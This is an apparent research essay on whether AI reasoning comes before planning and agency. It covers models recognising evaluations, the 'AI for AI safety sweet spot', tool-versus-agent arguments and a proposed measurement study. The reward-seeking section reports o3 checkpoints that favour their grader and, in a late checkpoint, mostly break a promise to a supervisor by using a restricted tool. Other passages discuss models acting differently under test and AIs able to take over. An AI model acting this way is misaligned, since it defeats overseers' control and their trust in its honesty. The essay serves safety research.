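The broadest comparison suggests that size helps a little. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 chat transcripts. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did about as well as chance, and the best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 on average, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. If that trend holds, instruction tuning helps as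 much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger. This agrees with the Olmo results, where SFT made the biggest difference to the probe.

A model's ability to recognize its own text is more closely related to its size. Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no effect at about 2 billion parameters and a steady increase up to 70 billion. But they compared different model families at each size, and the effect exists only in post-trained models.

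*EvalDetectBench* tested 12 recent frontier models on 746 transcripts and found that the newest model in each closed family was the best at detecting evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Model generations differ in more than size, so the improvement may not come from size alone.

### Does better reasoning bring awareness with it?

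*The Reasoning Trap* argues that better reasoning must increase situational awareness, because the rules of logic apply to any subject, including the model itself. A general improvement in reasoning would therefore improve the model's reasoning about itself. If the model already had some facts about itself, it would draw more conclusions from them, which amounts to more situational awareness. For example, a model might know that safety tests often involve a series of increasingly sensitive questions, notice that a conversation follows this pattern, and conclude that it is probably in a test.

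This is a plausible account of how a strong reasoner *could* become aware of its situation, but it doesn't prove that one will. The first step is true of logical rules, but the experiments with mathematics training showed that a model's gains in one field often fail to carry over to others, depending on the training method. The third step assumes that a model will draw the conclusions available to it, although nothing may prompt it to think about its own situation while it solves an equation.

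The paper's theorem is also weaker than its title suggests. It states that when reasoning improves, awareness will not fall, and that it will rise if the improvement is "sufficiently large". A model whose reasoning improved for years with no change in awareness would not contradict it. The paper does commit itself to more when it proposes that gains in deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) multiply:

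gain in awareness ∝ (1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1

where each δ is the improvement in one kind of reasoning. If all three improve by 10%, the expression is 0.331, and if only one improves by 30%, it is 0.30. The interaction between them matters little until the improvements are large, and the paper offers no measurements in support of the formula.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Nayan and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning, and the AUROC for recognising tests changed by less than 0.015 each time. More reasoning when answering evidently didn't help these models, though the theorem concerns models that have become better reasoners through training. o3 did improve in this way, and its remarks about alignment tests increased tenfold. But the scenario that changed only the incentive showed that such remarks can increase with no change in what the model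 knows. At most, the evidence supports the claim that reasoning helps a model use information about its situation once it has the information and a reason to use it.

### Before or after planning?

Frontier models could tell operating contexts apart, a basic form of the second level of situational awareness, before they could plan well in unfamiliar settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had the best AUROC on EvalDetectBench (0.89) but scored 0.5% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It could already complete software tasks that take people many hours, so although it recognised tests before it could plan generally, it had some ability to plan.

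The two scores have no common scale, and EvalDetectBench makes recognition as easy as possible by prompting the model directly to say whether a transcript comes from a test, using the questions that suit that model best. Raising the subject unprompted is harder, and acting on the answer is harder still. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked for signs that models act on it by comparing responses to the same prompt. Over RLVR, Olmo 3 seemed increasingly more likely to refuse a harmful request when its reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't, but the results varied too much between checkpoints to be conclusive.

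So models seem to learn the information early but start using it later. The "reasoning first" answer predicts this, but "both together" also predicts that use will grow alongside planning. Tests were mentioned in 21% of Olmo's SFT responses, which is direct evidence for "training decides". Researchers would need to measure awareness and planning in the same checkpoints to choose between these answers.

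Asvin G. and Lindsey came closest. Besides testing whether models recognise their own text, they asked Llama 3.1 70B open questions such as "Think of a food". The post-trained model returned to the same few topics far more often than the base model did, as if it had settled on one before writing. When the researchers replaced stored activations from the question with those for another topic, the model wrongly reported, at some point in the process, that someone else had begun its answer. This happened for all eight topics, which suggests that the model was comparing its answer with a stored intention. But settling on a food is a very small plan, and a model that always picks the same one has little need to plan. The study also compared only the base and post-trained models, and the post-trained model showed both abilities, so the comparison can't establish which came first.

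Olmo 3 is the obvious model for further study. Researchers have measured its representation of tests, its remarks about them and its recognition of its own text at every stage of post-training, but none of these studies tested whether the same checkpoints could carry out and revise a plan in unfamiliar software. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) instead tracks agentic abilities through five stages of pretraining in a 30-billion-parameter model. Its developers added records of agents at work only from the third stage. Testing those checkpoints for evaluation awareness would show whether it rises before these records are added or when they are.

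A third experiment would test whether models copy remarks about tests from the SFT data or learn to make them on their own. Developers could remove every such remark from the data, retrain the model and follow it through reinforcement learning. If the remarks still appeared, at about the point where the model began to succeed at long tasks, that would be much stronger evidence for a link between awareness and planning than any of these studies provides.

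## Would a period of capable non-agents last?

Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe. This requires a period when AI can do that work but is not yet too dangerous to use. Some people expect such a period because they think systems will reason well but plan too poorly to act as agents. Others expect only that systems will be able to help with safety research before they can overpower humanity. Either claim can be true without the other, though people often merge them.

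### Unable to plan, or unable to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes the claim about power. He calls the period in question the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and sets two conditions for it:

- Frontier AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research, the assessment of risk and society's ability to hold back dangerous development, if people can get them to do the work.
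- Given society's defences, the systems have no way of disempowering humanity that would have more than a trivial chance of success.

He says in a footnote that a system that can't act as an agent would meet the second condition. A capable agent facing strong enough defences would also meet it, so the sweet spot doesn't require non-agents.

| System | Non-agentic? | In the sweet spot? |
|---|---|---|
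| Proves theorems but can't contribute to safety | Yes | No |
| Answers hard safety research questions but plans poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Runs safety experiments for days but couldn't defeat society's defences | No | Yes |
| Plans and acts well enough to overpower humanity | No | No |

Frontier models now plan well enough to work as agents for hours or days, so agents that can help but can't take over matter most for the near future. A period when agents can help but can't take over could last longer than any period of capable non-agents, or begin only after such a period had ended.

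Carlsmith suggests that developers might do best to slow down inside the sweet spot, because AI systems could use the extra time for safety work. In an earlier pause, people would have to do most of that work themselves. But he also gives reasons to slow down earlier. Early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier, and developers who race ahead while promising to stop at the last moment give others good reason to doubt them.

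He isn't sure there will be a sweet spot. The abilities needed to transform safety research might arrive together with the abilities needed to disempower humanity, or even after them. If there is a gap, AI progress might be so fast that developers pass through it in a few months. They might also fail to get useful safety work out of systems capable of it, or fail to notice that they are in the sweet spot.

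He also worries that AI might learn to speed up AI development well before it learns to do good safety research. Wei's law about verification gives a reason to expect this order, because a developer can check within hours whether a change made training faster, while finding out whether a safety argument was right may take years.

A commenter on the essay objected that it treats capability as a single quantity, but accepted this for a toy model. A single quantity can't describe a system that is strong at reasoning and weak at planning. If such a system is possible, developers might be able to aim for the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones.

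### Building a reasoner without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field without any single system pursuing goals of its own. He described a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stop. The collection is general because it can develop new services when people need them. Services also do the AI research, by proposing, training and testing new systems, so AI can speed up its own development without any agent that rewrites itself.

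Suppose a health ministry wants to run a vaccine trial. Several AI services draft competing plans, another looks for flaws in them, and officials choose one. If developers score each planner only on the quality of its draft, training doesn't reward it for getting the draft adopted or making the trial succeed. The officials can then use AI to plan the trial while remaining the only ones who pursue its success.

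The difficulty is in joining the services, because someone or something has to decide which one to call next and what to do when a result is wrong. If officials do this, the project moves at their pace. If a service does it, that service needs general planning ability and behaves much like an agent for as long as the project lasts. Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of services but denied that they would need to.

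The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed would keep reasoning and goals apart within a single system. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The answer is an average over the theories, weighted by how probable each one is given the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

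Suppose the system gives one theory of a disease a probability of 70% and its rival 30%. A drug has a 90% chance of working if the first theory is true and a 20% chance if the rival is true. The drug's overall chance of working is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the drug to work. By contrast, reinforcement learning on real tasks strengthens whatever brings about the rewarded result.

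This separation fails if the system's answers can change the outcomes it is scored on. If developers trained it on how well its published forecasts came true, it could score better by causing the events it predicted. For example, publishing a forecast of a bank run might start one. The developers therefore have to train it on data that its answers can't influence. They would also have to give up much of the reinforcement learning that made current models good at reasoning, and nobody knows how much ability the system would lose as a result.

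A less demanding option is to limit what a system can do without trying to change its goals. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes systems that are strong in the abilities a job requires and weak in those that would make them dangerous. An AI laboratory assistant, for example, would need to know how to read papers and design experiments, but not how to persuade people or copy itself to another computer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already has this mix of strengths and weaknesses. The essay also notes that language models of early 2025 had uneven abilities. For example, o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly.

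That unevenness is weaker evidence now that frontier models can complete games nobody has explained to them. AlphaFold is still a good example, but its developers trained it for one task rather than removing abilities from a general model. Mateusz also rules out using bounded systems to automate alignment research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to say which abilities are safe to include. Such systems could still do parts of the research that people can check. So the method seems to work best in fields like drug discovery and worst for automating alignment research, the job that makes the sweet spot attractive.

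### Would a helpful AI notice that it was misaligned?

Joe Rogero argued in 2025 that the sweet spot probably doesn't exist, because an AI able to solve alignment would also discover that its own goals differed from what people wanted. Instructions conflict, he notes, and a system that consulted a person about every trade-off would never get anything done, so it must judge which ones are important enough to ask about. A system that does this well is good at reconciling competing aims, and Rogero expects it to be equally good at reconciling its own. Alignment research would then require it to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AI systems, so he thinks it would very likely examine its own motives too.

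Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked why the system's goals would be misaligned. He thought it reasonably likely that systems of this ability wouldn't scheme against people even after they came to understand their own motives better. Rogero answered that the plan assumes misalignment, since anyone who could already give a powerful system the right goals wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. In his view, developers know how to train systems to be competent but not how to train them to be good.

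They also meant different things by alignment. Rogero meant a system that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflection. Greenblatt wanted a system that reliably pursues its developers' aims while it does safety research, which he considered a much weaker requirement. Under his plan, less capable systems contribute a great deal of labour to aligning slightly more capable ones, which then take over the research. He expected those successors to need only slightly more ability than the best human experts. He agreed that systems trusted with *all* the safety work could probably seize power if they wanted to, so he did not rely on finding a system that could do all the work but was too weak to rebel.

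Greenblatt seems right that Rogero's answer is insufficient. A system could be safe enough to assist with research without anyone knowing how to align a much more powerful one, just as a bank can trust a clerk without knowing how to design an incorruptible person. But this reply holds only if training can produce such a system and developers can tell that it has. Rogero's argument is also weak when applied to a true non-agent, because a system without goals has no misaligned goals to discover. The argument applies to systems that carry out research over months, which need to plan. Replacing them with non-agents would avoid his objection only if people or other software did the planning.

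### From tool to agent

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who have tool AIs will go on to build agents, for two reasons. An agent is worth more to its owner because it acts without waiting for a person to approve each step. In high-speed trading, a program that only recommended trades would lose to one that made them. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, while a tool is limited to the data and computing time its designers give it.

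Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up fairly well, since language models improved a great deal once they could decide how long to reason and when to run code. But a model can make these choices while working only on the problem it was given. A theorem prover that chooses which lemma to try next gains most of the benefit Gwern describes without pursuing any aim outside mathematics. The economic claim is a stronger reason to doubt that a non-agentic period would last, because customers who want a flight booked or a program fixed would rather have it done for them than be told how to do it.

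Turning a reasoner into an agent takes little extra software. A basic scaffold runs a loop:

1. It gives the model the goal, a list of possible actions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a folder.
3. The scaffold carries out the action.
4. It adds the result to the record, including any error message.
5. It returns to the first step, until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

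If the model gives only probabilities, as a Scientist AI would, the scaffold can also do the choosing. It lists the available actions, asks how likely the goal is after each one, and picks the highest:

chosen action = the a for which P(goal | record, a) is largest

A predictor that could answer this accurately in unfamiliar settings would already have the judgement that planning requires, even if it had never planned anything. If the predictor is weaker, the scaffold has to search further ahead by brute force. With five options per step, there are 625 possible sequences over four steps and nearly ten million over ten.

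Strict non-agents, the ones that plan poorly, would therefore remain non-agents for some time even when placed in a scaffold. But even their limits may be less firm than they look, since a harness organised planning for weaker models on ARC-AGI-3.

Personal agents on sale in 2026 are evidence that people want systems that act. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

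Setting up an account is easy, and these figures don't show how many people let the agents do anything important, or that demand for plain question-answering has fallen. But a non-agentic period would end as soon as one large developer decided to sell agents that worked, and at least two were competing to do so. To prolong such a period, developers would have to agree not to sell them, or governments would have to stop them.

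### Does training turn reasoners into goal-pursuers?

A developer that refuses to build agents might still end up with a model that pursues a goal. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to aim at the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from the same o3 capabilities run in which remarks about alignment tests had become more common.

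They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because if the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users will act the same as one that cares about its score.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a copy of the model on them. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If G is the grader, D the other party, and f and ¬f the two styles, the measure is

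gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The comparison needs the conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. In early trials with a single party's preferences, this was what happened.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps in the model's behavior changed comparatively little during training. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular.

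The researchers then tested the model on a choice with more at stake. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On these figures, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account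 of the study, reports the same pattern in a test about falsifying records.

The experiment is good evidence that training for capability can make a model steer towards a target that its developers didn't choose. When the model's beliefs about how to reach a high score changed, its actions changed too, which is close to what Soares means by wanting. But these checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. A high score on the present task is also a very short-range goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, and such a model has no evident reason to make long-term plans.

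In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much smaller in scale than o3's, which might explain the difference. A weaker model may also represent graders less precisely, so that documents about graders affect it less.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

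A behaviour can spread through reinforcement learning only if the model already shows it sometimes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how fast it spreads. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā better than the average for their group, then each batch of training adds

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The formula multiplies how common the behaviour is by how much it helps. For two rival behaviours whose average scores differ by g standard deviations, it follows that the log-odds of the better one grow by 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch. Growth is very slow while the behaviour is rare.

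| Starting share of attempts | Batches needed to reach half of all attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 unit |
| 1% | About 8 units |
| 0.1% | About 76 units |

This explains how a model could show little reward-seeking through a good deal of reinforcement learning and then change quickly. It also means that earlier stages of training have a large influence, because they set the starting share. The Beam developers found that a model's behaviour after SFT helps predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that some behaviours become much more or less common in between.

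Training in more varied environments can favour a general strategy over narrow tricks. Suppose a model trains in N environments and each has its own trick that scores well only there. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards scores just as well in every environment. With a fixed amount of training, each trick gets practice in only one Nth of the batches, while the general strategy gets practice in all of them. If the tricks start at 10% and the general strategy at 1%, the table implies that the general strategy will spread first once there are more than about eight environments. If the general strategy starts at 0.1%, the threshold is about 76. This calculation assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the rest, so real training would probably need more variety.

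*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like these, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

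The same reasoning applies to planning, because looking ahead and checking whether a step worked are useful in almost any environment. Varied training should therefore encourage general planning along with reward-seeking. Training a model on a single field would create less of this pressure, which favors Drexler's bounded services. But customers pay for systems that can do many kinds of work, and the obvious way to make them is to train on many kinds of work.

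What the developer rewards also matters. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argued that training which rewards outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another answered that developers could reward a good result only if the model reached it through acceptable reasoning. That might well produce a better-behaved system, but it wouldn't produce a non-agent, because the model would still be learning to achieve results.

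### The planning overhang

If a non-agentic period did last, its end could be more dangerous because excellent forecasting and planning tools might already exist when the first agent with its own goals appeared. People who worry about this "planning overhang" point out that the agent could consult those tools. Researchers once expected the first agents to plan badly and fail, which would let people learn from the failures, but an agent with good tools might skip that stage. The idea comes from the older "hardware overhang", in which a stock of fast computers lets a new AI program become powerful very quickly.

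On this view, making tools better at planning can increase the danger even if the tools are harmless. Raising a tool from below human level to human level helps people little, since they could already plan that well, but it greatly helps an agent that plans badly. Someone who believes this and thinks agents are coming anyway might conclude that developers should build agents sooner and slow down work on planning tools.

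The argument is strongest for tools that plan well and lack only goals. In a strictly non-agentic period, the tools would plan poorly, so a new agent could use their mathematics and their knowledge of chemistry but would gain little judgement about what to do next. But Drexler also argued that a world with superhuman services could use them to secure itself before any dangerous agent appeared, which would make it much harder to overpower than today's world. Whether the overhang favours the agent or the defenders therefore depends on how people have used the tools to prepare, if at all.

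So far developers have not allowed much of an overhang. They began putting language models into agent loops in 2023, when the models were still bad at acting as agents, and the models and loops have improved together since. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from two settings changes shows that a smaller overhang can go unnoticed for months. A large overhang would be more likely if governments banned agents but let reasoning models keep improving, and the ban later failed. The first agents after the ban would start with the best reasoning available, and nobody would have recent practice dealing with weaker ones.

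## How could a non-agentic period be measured?

Estimates of how far planning has lagged behind reasoning in released models range from zero to more than two years, depending on the tests and passing scores. Measuring both abilities throughout the same training runs, using pairs of tests that differ only in how much planning they require, would give a more reliable estimate.

### Defining the gap

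For a model m and a passing score θ, the gap is the emergence time of planning minus the emergence time of reasoning:

G(m, θ) = t\*(planning, m) − t\*(reasoning, m)

A positive gap means that reasoning came first. Within a training run, the natural unit for the gap is tokens. Across model sizes, a ratio is easier to interpret. If a model needs 1 billion parameters to pass the reasoning test and 7 billion to pass the planning test, the gap is a factor of seven. Across generations, the gap is the number of months between the first release that passes the reasoning test and the first that passes the planning test.

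Some runs will end before the model passes the planning test. If a model passes the reasoning test at 300 billion tokens and training stops at 2 trillion, the gap is at least 1.7 trillion tokens. Leaving such runs out would make the average gap look too short, because they tend to have the longest gaps.

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes, because larger models learn more from each token. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) instead used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters did about equally well on school mathematics and general knowledge when their losses were equal. A study of several sizes should therefore report the gap in loss as well as in tokens.

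### Choosing the models

The ideal models would be large enough to plan, with many saved checkpoints and several runs from different seeds. Public collections offer only some of these. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released the ten-seed Pythia runs that Baherwani's team later used, with 154 checkpoints per run. But these models have at most 410 million parameters, and all of them scored at chance on the harder multiple-choice tests, including one of logic questions. Their scores on a planning test would stay near zero throughout training, so they couldn't show which ability appears first. Olmo 3 is large enough to be worth testing, but it has only one pretraining run at each size.

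Cost explains much of this. *Pythia* (2023) ruled out training 25 seeds because the computing would have cost about $10 million. A smaller experiment is now more affordable. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations for 2 trillion tokens. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, this takes about 58,000 chip-hours and costs about $117,000. Five seeds would cost a little under $600,000, before any post-training.

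Average scores vary little between seeds, but scores on individual tests can vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. But the training method's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown the method either helping or hurting. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs had unusual final scores, and both had sudden jumps in training loss.

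Two runs with similar scores may also get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ settled at about 0.5. The tests therefore need hundreds of questions, so that the result doesn't depend on which ones a particular run gets right.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the randomness either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two 150-million-parameter models trained with the same seed were 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for models trained with different seeds.

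### Building matched pairs of tasks

Suppose a computer has three nearly full drives whose folders need rearranging. In the reasoning version of the task, the model receives a list of twelve moves and has to work out where every folder ends up and how much space remains. In the planning version, it starts with the same drives and folders but receives the desired arrangement, and has to find twelve moves that produce it. Moving the largest folder first leaves no room for the others later, even though it looks sensible.

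The two versions use the same knowledge and the same number of steps, but only the planning version requires looking ahead. Its designer can control how far ahead by changing how many moves pass before a bad first choice causes trouble.

Finding a plan is usually harder for people than following one, so the designer can make the arithmetic in the reasoning version more awkward until volunteers are equally fast and accurate on both versions. This match is imperfect because arithmetic that slows a person down may be easy for a model. A useful control is therefore a second planning version with the same format and number of moves, but where the obvious next move always works, so the model doesn't need to look ahead. If a model fails both planning versions, its problem probably isn't planning.

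These tasks still give the model all the information at the start. To test general planning, another version should have the model act one move at a time, find out the folder sizes for itself and cope with a copy that fails halfway. In the matching task for reasoning, the model reads a log of the same events and works out the state of the drives. The whole set should cover several unfamiliar settings, such as a rail yard and a hospital rota, so that a model can't score highly by using one memorised trick.

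### Running the study

With five training runs and 400 matched pairs, the study could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the passing scores and the method of analysis before testing any model.
2. Take copies of each checkpoint, finish their training by briefly lowering the learning rate, and fine-tune them on a small set of practice problems.
3. Test each copy on both halves of every pair, with the same scaffolds for both.
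4. Test situational awareness separately.
5. Record an ability as having emerged when the model passes at two checkpoints in a row.
6. Calculate the gap within each run, then average over the runs and give an interval.

A run that learns everything slowly will develop both abilities late, and subtracting within each run removes most of that shared delay.

In the fifth step, a planning study should test checkpoints throughout the run, because a model may lose an ability after gaining it. Baherwani and colleagues searched for the point of emergence by testing a checkpoint in the middle, then the middle of the earlier or later half, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if the model never loses the ability. They checked that this held for their simple tasks, but in van der Wal's runs, average accuracy fell later in training at every size except the largest.

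A study should score at least three parts of situational awareness separately: whether the model knows facts about itself, whether it recognizes tests, and whether it uses that information when it would help. When measuring test recognition, the study should control for format, as Nayan's team did. It should also report separately when each one emerges. The earlier evidence suggests that models have the information before they use it, and averaging would hide that pattern.

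### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher tests a model every 200 billion tokens. The model's reasoning improves in the same way in cases A and B, but its planning does not.

| Tokens (billions) | Reasoning score | Planning score, case A | Planning score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 5% | 29% |
| 400 | 62% | 16% | 61% |
| 600 | 81% | 41% | 66% |
| 800 | 86% | 63% | 72% |
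| 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 81% |

The gap depends on the passing score as follows:

| Passing score | Gap in case A (billions of tokens) | Gap in case B (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 0 |
| 60% | 400 | 0 |
| 80% | 400 | 400 |

A researcher who used only the 80% threshold would report the same gap in both cases. In case A, planning is late at every threshold. In case B, planning and reasoning improve together up to about 60%, and planning then improves more slowly. The model in case B is an unreliable agent for several hundred billion tokens of training, which is different from a good reasoner that can't plan.

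Checkpoints 200 billion tokens apart also give only rough timings. In case A, the model passed 60% on reasoning between 200 and 400 billion tokens and on planning between 600 and 800 billion, so the gap could be anywhere from 200 to 600 billion tokens. Suppose the researcher therefore tests every 20 billion tokens and repeats case A with five seeds, still using the 60% threshold.

| Seed | Reasoning emerges (billions of tokens) | Planning emerges (billions of tokens) | Gap |
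|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 720 | 420 |
| 2 | 340 | 700 | 360 |
| 3 | 280 | 780 | 500 |
| 4 | 320 | 660 | 340 |
| 5 | 360 | 840 | 480 |

The average gap across the five runs is 420 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 71 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 420 ± 2.78 × 71/√5, or 332 to 508 billion tokens.

Suppose that five seeds of case B, at the 80% threshold, have gaps of 640, 60, 520, −40 and 820 billion tokens. The average is 400 billion, almost the same as before, but the interval runs from −64 to 864 billion, so the true gap could be zero. In one of the five runs, planning came first.

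### When a model can't follow the test format

Early checkpoints of a base model often fail to answer in the requested form. If the planning test needs a longer answer than the reasoning test, these failures alone can produce a gap between the two scores. For example, a model that writes each move correctly 95% of the time will write a list of twelve without a mistake only 54% of the time, however good its plan is. A control task in which the model only has to copy out a twelve-move plan would reveal this problem.

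Some measures can mislead in the other direction. When Bharadwaj and Kirk counted remarks about tests in Olmo 3's reasoning, they reported the rate both among all responses and among those in the correct format. Suppose an early checkpoint produces 1,000 responses, of which only 100 follow the format and contain readable reasoning, and five of those mention a test. The rate is 0.5% of all responses but 5% of correctly formatted ones. If a later checkpoint always follows the format and mentions a test in 30 of 1,000 responses, both rates are 3%. Awareness then appears to rise sixfold by the first measure and fall by the second, so a study should report both.

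### Abilities that prompting doesn't reveal

A model may have most of what a task requires but fail when someone simply asks it to do the task. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can reveal an ability much earlier than prompting does. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, on particular tasks and modelled the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

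where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Since loss falls during training, a higher E means earlier emergence. Fine-tuning raised E, and more examples raised it further, roughly following

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when future models would succeed without fine-tuning. On the four standard tests, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of loss of the true point. In some cases they worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing as the ones tested. The method also gives a range of likely values for E, which suits a study of timing.

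Measuring a non-agentic period requires the opposite extrapolation. The researcher wants to know how early planning *could* appear with good training. Here is how that might change case A, again with invented numbers:

| Practice problems per checkpoint | Reasoning passes 60% (billions of tokens) | Planning passes 60% (billions of tokens) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 100 | 360 | 560 | 200 |
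| 1,000 | 340 | 440 | 100 |

Three quarters of the original gap has disappeared. However, training on 1,000 planning problems might teach the model to plan rather than reveal an ability the original checkpoint already had. Using different settings for practice and testing would help, because a model is unlikely to learn general planning from a few hundred problems about rail yards and then apply it to hospitals unless it already had most of the ability. There is still no sharp line between revealing an ability and teaching it, but the distinction matters less for safety. If a little fine-tuning turns a checkpoint into an agent, anyone with access to its parameters can do the same, so nobody should count on it to remain a non-agent.

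The choice of practice problems can also affect the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning data sets can give substantially different scores. It proposes reinforcement learning on the test tasks themselves, which needs no separate training set. But reinforcement learning would have few successes to reinforce in early checkpoints that almost never succeed. Using at least two sets of practice problems for both halves of the test would show how much the choice matters.

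The brief reduction in the learning rate serves a similar purpose because, as the EvoLM experiments showed, mid-run checkpoints understate what a model could do.

### Scaffolds, leaked questions and models that recognise tests

A scaffold can change the planning score a lot, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The study should test at least a plain prompt, a scaffold that keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and one that has the model write a plan and check it after every move. None of them should contain advice about the tasks. If planning emerges after 800 billion training tokens with the plain prompt but after 450 billion with the plan-and-check scaffold, users could have a working agent at 450 billion. The difference between the scaffolds would also show what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

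Leaked test questions would probably make the gap look too long, because the web contains far more solved mathematics problems than records of agents at work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary training measurements can't distinguish a leak from a real improvement, since both lower the loss and raise the score. It recommends test questions written after the training data was collected, or withheld variants of existing ones. A program can generate thousands of new folder puzzles this way.

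Audits can catch test questions that have leaked into the training tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes copies of test questions from training on related tasks. A planning study has to account for both, because a puzzle the model has never seen is still familiar if it has trained on a million similar ones. The Pythia seeds allow a more exact check of whether a model had read a given text before a given checkpoint, because Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled training data for each seed.

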